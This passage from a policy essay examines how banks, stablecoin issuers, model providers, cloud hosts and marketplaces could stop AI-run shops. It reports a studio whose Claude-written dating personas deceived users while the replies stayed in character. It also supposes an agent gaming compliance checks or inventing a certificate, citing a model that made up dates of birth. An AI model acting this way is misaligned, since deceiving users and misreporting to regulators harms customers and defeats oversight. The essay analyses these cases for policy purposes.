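The comparison exaggerates the danger where existing law works. A ban on unsafe chargers applies from the shop's first sale, so its customers don't have to wait three years for a rule about AI managers. What matters most for them is how long it takes someone to connect a fire with the shop, and then to stop the shop. Uber's history is discouraging about how long stopping it could take, because Uber received an order to stop in its fifth month and kept operating.

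A government can shorten the wait for a tailored rule by starting early, as Delaware has done. Even there, the AI Commission had until January 2026 to draft its bill, and the surviving draft dates from June. Enforcement would take more time after the law passed. To reach thousands of firms within weeks, regulators would need power over a few companies that all the others had to use, much as the SEC had in 2010.

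## Control through banks, cloud hosts and model providers

An online shop that no investigator can trace still needs other companies to process its card payments, host its website and run its AI model. There are far fewer of these intermediaries than there could be automated firms. A regulator with power over the intermediaries might stop 1,000 shops with a few orders, as long as someone could tell them which customers to cut off.

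| Intermediary | What it sees | What it can stop | Who suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card processor | The owner's name and the firm's payments | Card sales and payments to suppliers | A business that can't pay its staff |
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer, but seldom the name behind a wallet | Transfers of its own tokens | People who received tokens from a suspect |
| Cloud host | Who pays the bill and how much computing they use | The website and the agent | Other businesses that share the account |
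| Model provider | The agent's instructions and messages | The agent's use of that model | People who use the model lawfully |
| Marketplace or advertising platform | Listings, adverts and complaints | Contact with new customers | Honest sellers that look suspicious |

### Banks and card networks

Banks check who owns a firm, so they usually know the most about who is behind it. They must also report suspicious payments to the Treasury, normally within 30 days of noticing them. A bank or payment processor can close an account much sooner.

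Card networks can track owners from one company to the next. When a bank stops handling a shop's card payments because of fraud, Mastercard requires the bank to add the shop and its main owners to a shared list for five years. Other banks check this list before they accept a new merchant. An owner who abandoned one company and opened another would therefore have trouble taking cards again, unless a new person signed the application as a front.

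Research on spam shows how much online sellers depend on banks. In 2011, computer scientists led by Kirill Levchenko traced the businesses behind junk email for pills, fake watches and pirated software. The sellers used many web addresses, but three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods in the study.

Pressure on banks can also hurt lawful businesses. A bank earns very little from a small shop, so closing a doubtful account is often cheaper than investigating it. From 2013, the US Justice Department investigated banks that dealt with payday lenders and other trades it considered prone to fraud. Lawful firms complained that banks were dropping them to avoid trouble, and the department ended the programme in 2017.

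Even accurate screening would flag many honest firms. Suppose 5,000 of Britain's roughly five million companies are automated shops selling dangerous goods. A program that spots 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of all other companies would flag 4,500 of these shops and almost 50,000 harmless businesses. If banks closed every flagged account, about eleven in twelve closures would be mistakes.

### Stablecoin issuers

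An owner who replaces banks with stablecoins comes to depend on the company that issues them. The two best-known issuers are Tether, whose token is USDT, and Circle, whose token is USDC. Daodu (2026) explains in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that the programs recording who holds these tokens contain a blacklist. Once the issuer adds a wallet's address to the blacklist, the wallet can no longer send that issuer's tokens.

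The issuers used their blacklists on 29 October 2026, after thieves robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They froze over $2.38 billion that day, according to CNA's *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident*. Tether said it acted within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs said the freezes happened within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

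Binance said others had helped bring the total frozen to about $3 billion, less than half of the $6.4 billion stolen. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, but a few networks have their own emergency controls. Daodu reports that the security council of one such network, Arbitrum, froze 8,425 ether.

An hour is far less than the years regulators have taken to deal with earlier kinds of business. But Binance knew almost immediately that it had lost money, and anyone could follow the tokens on the blockchain. With a shop selling chargers that overheat, there would be no such warning, and somebody would have to link the shop's wallet to the fires before asking for a freeze.

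Freezes are also routine. Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses holding over $2.24 billion in 12 months, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* by the law firm EMM Legal. Tether says it works with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries.

#### Getting the money back

Freezing a firm's tokens stops it from spending them but doesn't pay its victims. Tether says it has frozen more than $7 billion. It has returned about $1.2 billion of that to owners and law enforcement by issuing new tokens. Much of the rest was frozen recently, including the Binance money.

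A Wisconsin court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and Circle did so immediately. A judge later signed a warrant requiring the company to invalidate those tokens and issue the same amount in new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle said it couldn't. Prosecutors accused it of disobeying the court, and Circle denied the accusation (ICIJ, *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*).

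American regulators want to remove this doubt. In April 2026, FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed detailed duties for approved stablecoin issuers in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). Issuers would need the technical ability to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) adds that issuers would have to be able to block transfers between people who had never dealt with them directly.

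This would help recover money from the shop that kept its takings in a digital wallet, because an issuer can cancel the tokens and create new ones for the victims without the wallet's key. The proposal would do less to identify the owner, because issuers would have to check only the customers who deal with them directly.

#### Frozen by mistake

Innocent people can lose access to their money too. In May 2026, Circle blacklisted a program run by the privacy company Zama to comply with a court order in a civil dispute. The program held about $12.5 million, and depositors who had nothing to do with the dispute could not reach their money for three days, according to The Defiant's *US Court Lifts Circle Freeze on Zama's $12.5M cUSDC Contract*. Two months earlier, Circle had frozen 16 wallets belonging to apparently unrelated businesses and soon restored one, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes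 one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*.

Of all the addresses Tether has blacklisted, it has removed only 3.6% from the list. That could mean it seldom makes mistakes, or that innocent holders find a freeze too hard to challenge.

### Model providers

The company that supplies an agent's model can see the agent's instructions and messages, which a bank can't, because they pass through the company's computers. It can also stop the agent immediately by closing the account.

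Providers close accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025. The company banned another 1.45 million accounts in the second half and, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

Fake accounts may explain most of the increase, since a single operation can open thousands. Detailed investigations are much rarer. When Anthropic studied how attackers used its models over the year to March 2026, it had enough information to assess 832 accounts thoroughly.

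Customers filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some customers will have moved to another provider instead of appealing. While a person can wait for an answer to an appeal, a business managed by an AI agent might stop trading until it gets one.

These bans enforce a contract. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists the grounds for a ban as repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-ups from unsupported places and breaches of its terms of service. A product safety regulator that wanted to stop an agent would need the provider's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

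#### A deception that no single conversation revealed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case close to an automated business. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for many of their supposed users, while advertising the service as entirely human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, partly to make video calls, which Claude could not do.

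Anthropic had about 2.36 million messages, but the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and recognising the fraud also required knowing what the apps had promised their users. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

The studio used other companies' models for images and short replies, so each provider saw only part of the business. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly reports that misuse is rarely limited to one platform. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared its findings with other AI companies, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded app store review.

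A provider would have similar trouble with the phone accessories shop. It could see the agent order a cheap charger, but it wouldn't learn about the fire unless a customer complained to the agent.

### Cloud hosts

A cloud host can take a website or an agent offline within minutes, though it usually knows less than a model provider about what the firm does. In the EU, a host that learns about illegal content and leaves it online can become liable for it.

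In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without adopting the rule. The rule would not have applied to an American owner of 1,000 AI-run shops. Even for a foreign owner, running the shops' agents would not have triggered the reporting requirement, because running an agent takes far less computing power than training a large model.

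Customer checks would be more useful if hosts also asked which companies an account served. An investigator who found one dangerous shop could then ask the host which others shared its account. The extra check would burden every small business that rents a server, and a determined owner could still give the name of a front.

### Marketplaces and advertising platforms

Among intermediaries, marketplaces have the clearest duties towards shoppers. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required American marketplaces to verify the identity, bank details and tax number of sellers who make at least 200 sales worth $5,000 or more in total in a year. In the EU, a safety authority can order a marketplace to remove a dangerous product within two working days.

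An owner could stay below the American threshold by dividing sales among many companies. A thousand shops with 199 sales each would make 199,000 sales without triggering the check. But setting up that many companies would cost a lot for such small sales.

Some platforms ban automated accounts. HurumoAI, a journalist's start-up, gave each of its AI agents a LinkedIn profile, and LinkedIn soon removed nearly all of them under its policy against bots. The co-chief executive, "Kyle", collected more than 300 connections before LinkedIn banned it too, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*. This is a very small test, and a human who posted an agent's words under their own name would be much harder to detect.

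The dating studio shows how a business can deceive a platform's reviewers. Its apps had a separate interface that appeared only during app store review, and the studio varied the code so that automated checks would not link the apps. Uber's Greyball program worked similarly.

Many shops sell through their own websites but still need customers to find them. In Andon's trial of 15 businesses, all 12 sales came through Google Ads. If Google had closed the advertising accounts, the businesses would have sold nothing.

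### Knowing which agent is which

Banks call their identity checks "know your customer", and some companies now propose "know your agent" checks as well. In a typical proposal, an agent carries a digital credential that shows who approved it and whom it acts for. Visa introduced a voluntary scheme in October 2025 in which an approved agent signs its messages to online shops, so that a shop can tell it from a malicious program.

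Schemes like this mainly identify agents that buy things. In the phone accessories shop, the agent is the seller, and the customer sees only a website. Hadfield's proposed register would cover both kinds of agent, but it would need legislation and businesses willing to check it.

Model providers could also ask more about their customers. For advanced biology, Anthropic concluded that software cannot reliably determine a user's intent from a request, and that the only safe course is to offer the most capable tools through programmes for trusted users. A milder rule for automated firms would require anyone who lets an agent manage a company to give the provider the company's registration number and the owner's name. The provider would then know if one person had 1,000 companies. Honest owners would lose some privacy, since the provider would hold their names alongside their business records.

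### Ways around the intermediaries

Resellers weaken providers' bans. Some use false identities and stolen cards to open accounts, then sell access to people the provider would refuse. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by one large operation, which quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts. The provider may see what a reseller's customers do without knowing who they are.

A firm can do without a model provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are some months behind the leading models, but the delay matters little for an ordinary shop. If a leading model could run a shop at a profit in 2027, an open-weight model could probably do it by 2028. The model's developer could not see the agent's messages or ban it. But the largest open-weight models need expensive computers, which most owners would probably rent from a cloud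 company.

A host in another country may ignore a regulator's order. The regulator can then try to have the shop's web address suspended or ask local internet providers to block the site. Technically skilled users can get around a block, but few people would bother to do that just to buy a phone charger.

#### What a shop cannot replace

| Intermediary | Could the phone accessories shop manage without it? | Could an agent selling data to other agents? |
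|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, with an open-weight model | Yes, with an open-weight model |
| Regulated cloud host | Yes, with a host abroad or its own computers | Yes, in the same way |
| Bank or card processor | Hardly, because most customers pay by card | Yes, if buyers pay in digital money |
| Stablecoin issuer | Yes, because it takes cards | Only if buyers accept something like bitcoin |
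| Marketplace or advertising platform | Only if it already has customers | Probably |

A business that must reach ordinary customers is therefore very unlikely to avoid all regulated intermediaries. It can replace its model and its host much more easily than its payment processor or its source of customers. Moving its registration to the Seychelles wouldn't help, because shoppers in London or Chicago would still pay by card. This partly answers LoPucki's argument about rivalry between jurisdictions. Governments that could not agree on company law could still act through payment companies, as American senators did when they pressed Visa and Mastercard to leave Libra.

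Criminals may find it easier than legitimate sellers to avoid intermediaries, because an extortion victim may buy bitcoin if the criminal demands it, whereas a shopper who dislikes the payment page can go elsewhere. Firms that trade only with other agents could also avoid most intermediaries, at least until they wanted ordinary money.

The intermediaries a firm depends on won't necessarily notice wrongdoing. The dating studio relied on two app stores, outside payment processors, a Google Cloud server and several AI models, and it still reached 25,000 people in two weeks. The companies providing these services could each have cut off part of the business if they had known about the deception.

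### Regulators with AI of their own

Intermediaries need to know which firms to stop, so their usefulness depends heavily on how quickly regulators can find those firms. AI already helps with simple tasks. The FCA's AI has cut the time for some cases from hours to minutes, and the US Treasury reported in October 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion lost to cheque fraud in a year. These results may not carry over to harder investigations, because cheque forgery is easier to define than carelessness in running a shop.

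Governments also tend to acquire new technology slowly. For example, the exchanges required to build the SEC's single record of trading replaced their main contractor in 2019, almost nine years after the flash crash. An automated firm can switch to a better model in an afternoon, while a public agency usually has to invite bids, check security and find the money in its budget.

#### Rules that wait until obeying them is cheap

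AI could also reduce the cost of following rules. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Compliance is hardest for small firms because they have no lawyers on staff. Much of the work, including tracking changes in the law, training employees and filing reports, happens on a computer, and O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to do more and more of it cheaply.

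They suggest using this to settle arguments about when to regulate. A legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying, a condition they call an "automatability trigger". Their example is a restriction on exporting AI models that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test for such models existed and met these conditions:

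- it wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- every affected company can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 a test;
- it produces a summary that a person can easily check.

Some costs would remain because AI agents can't guard a building or shorten a legally required six-month wait before a product's release. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that a trigger could delay a rule too long if dangerous AI arrived before the tool needed to comply with the rule.

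They wrote about rules for AI developers, but the idea may suit automated firms even better. An agent that can run a shop can probably also file its reports, so the means of compliance should arrive at about the same time as the danger. A law could require every online seller of electrical goods to send its safety certificates and its owner's name to its payment processor. The requirement would take effect once software could do this for less than $10 a year, which is small next to the roughly $350 it costs to keep a Delaware company going.

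O'Keefe and Frazier also imagine a company's AI asking a regulator's AI whether a plan is legal and getting an answer almost immediately. Under such a system, the shop's agent could have asked about the chargers before ordering them. But O'Keefe and Frazier think that humans alone should make some government decisions.

#### Satisfying the measure

In an interview with O'Keefe and Frazier in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein worried that companies would train their systems to satisfy the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. He cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Frazier replied that companies would have little reason to change their behaviour, because the AI would only report what they were already doing and would earn them no special reward. O'Keefe generally agreed.

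This reply is hard to reconcile with their own article, which suggests inspecting companies less often, or presuming that they obeyed the law, if they properly use approved compliance software. Under that proposal, companies that mislead the software would not receive these valuable rewards, but a regulator would first have to discover the deception. An agent told to get a certificate accepted might look for the least demanding laboratory or make one up, as Gemini 4 Neon made up dates of birth.

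Regulators would therefore still need to test some chargers themselves. If one shop in ten sold a dangerous charger, regulators who tested chargers from 20 randomly chosen shops would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. Investigators could then use their legal powers to ask banks which other shops had paid the same supplier.
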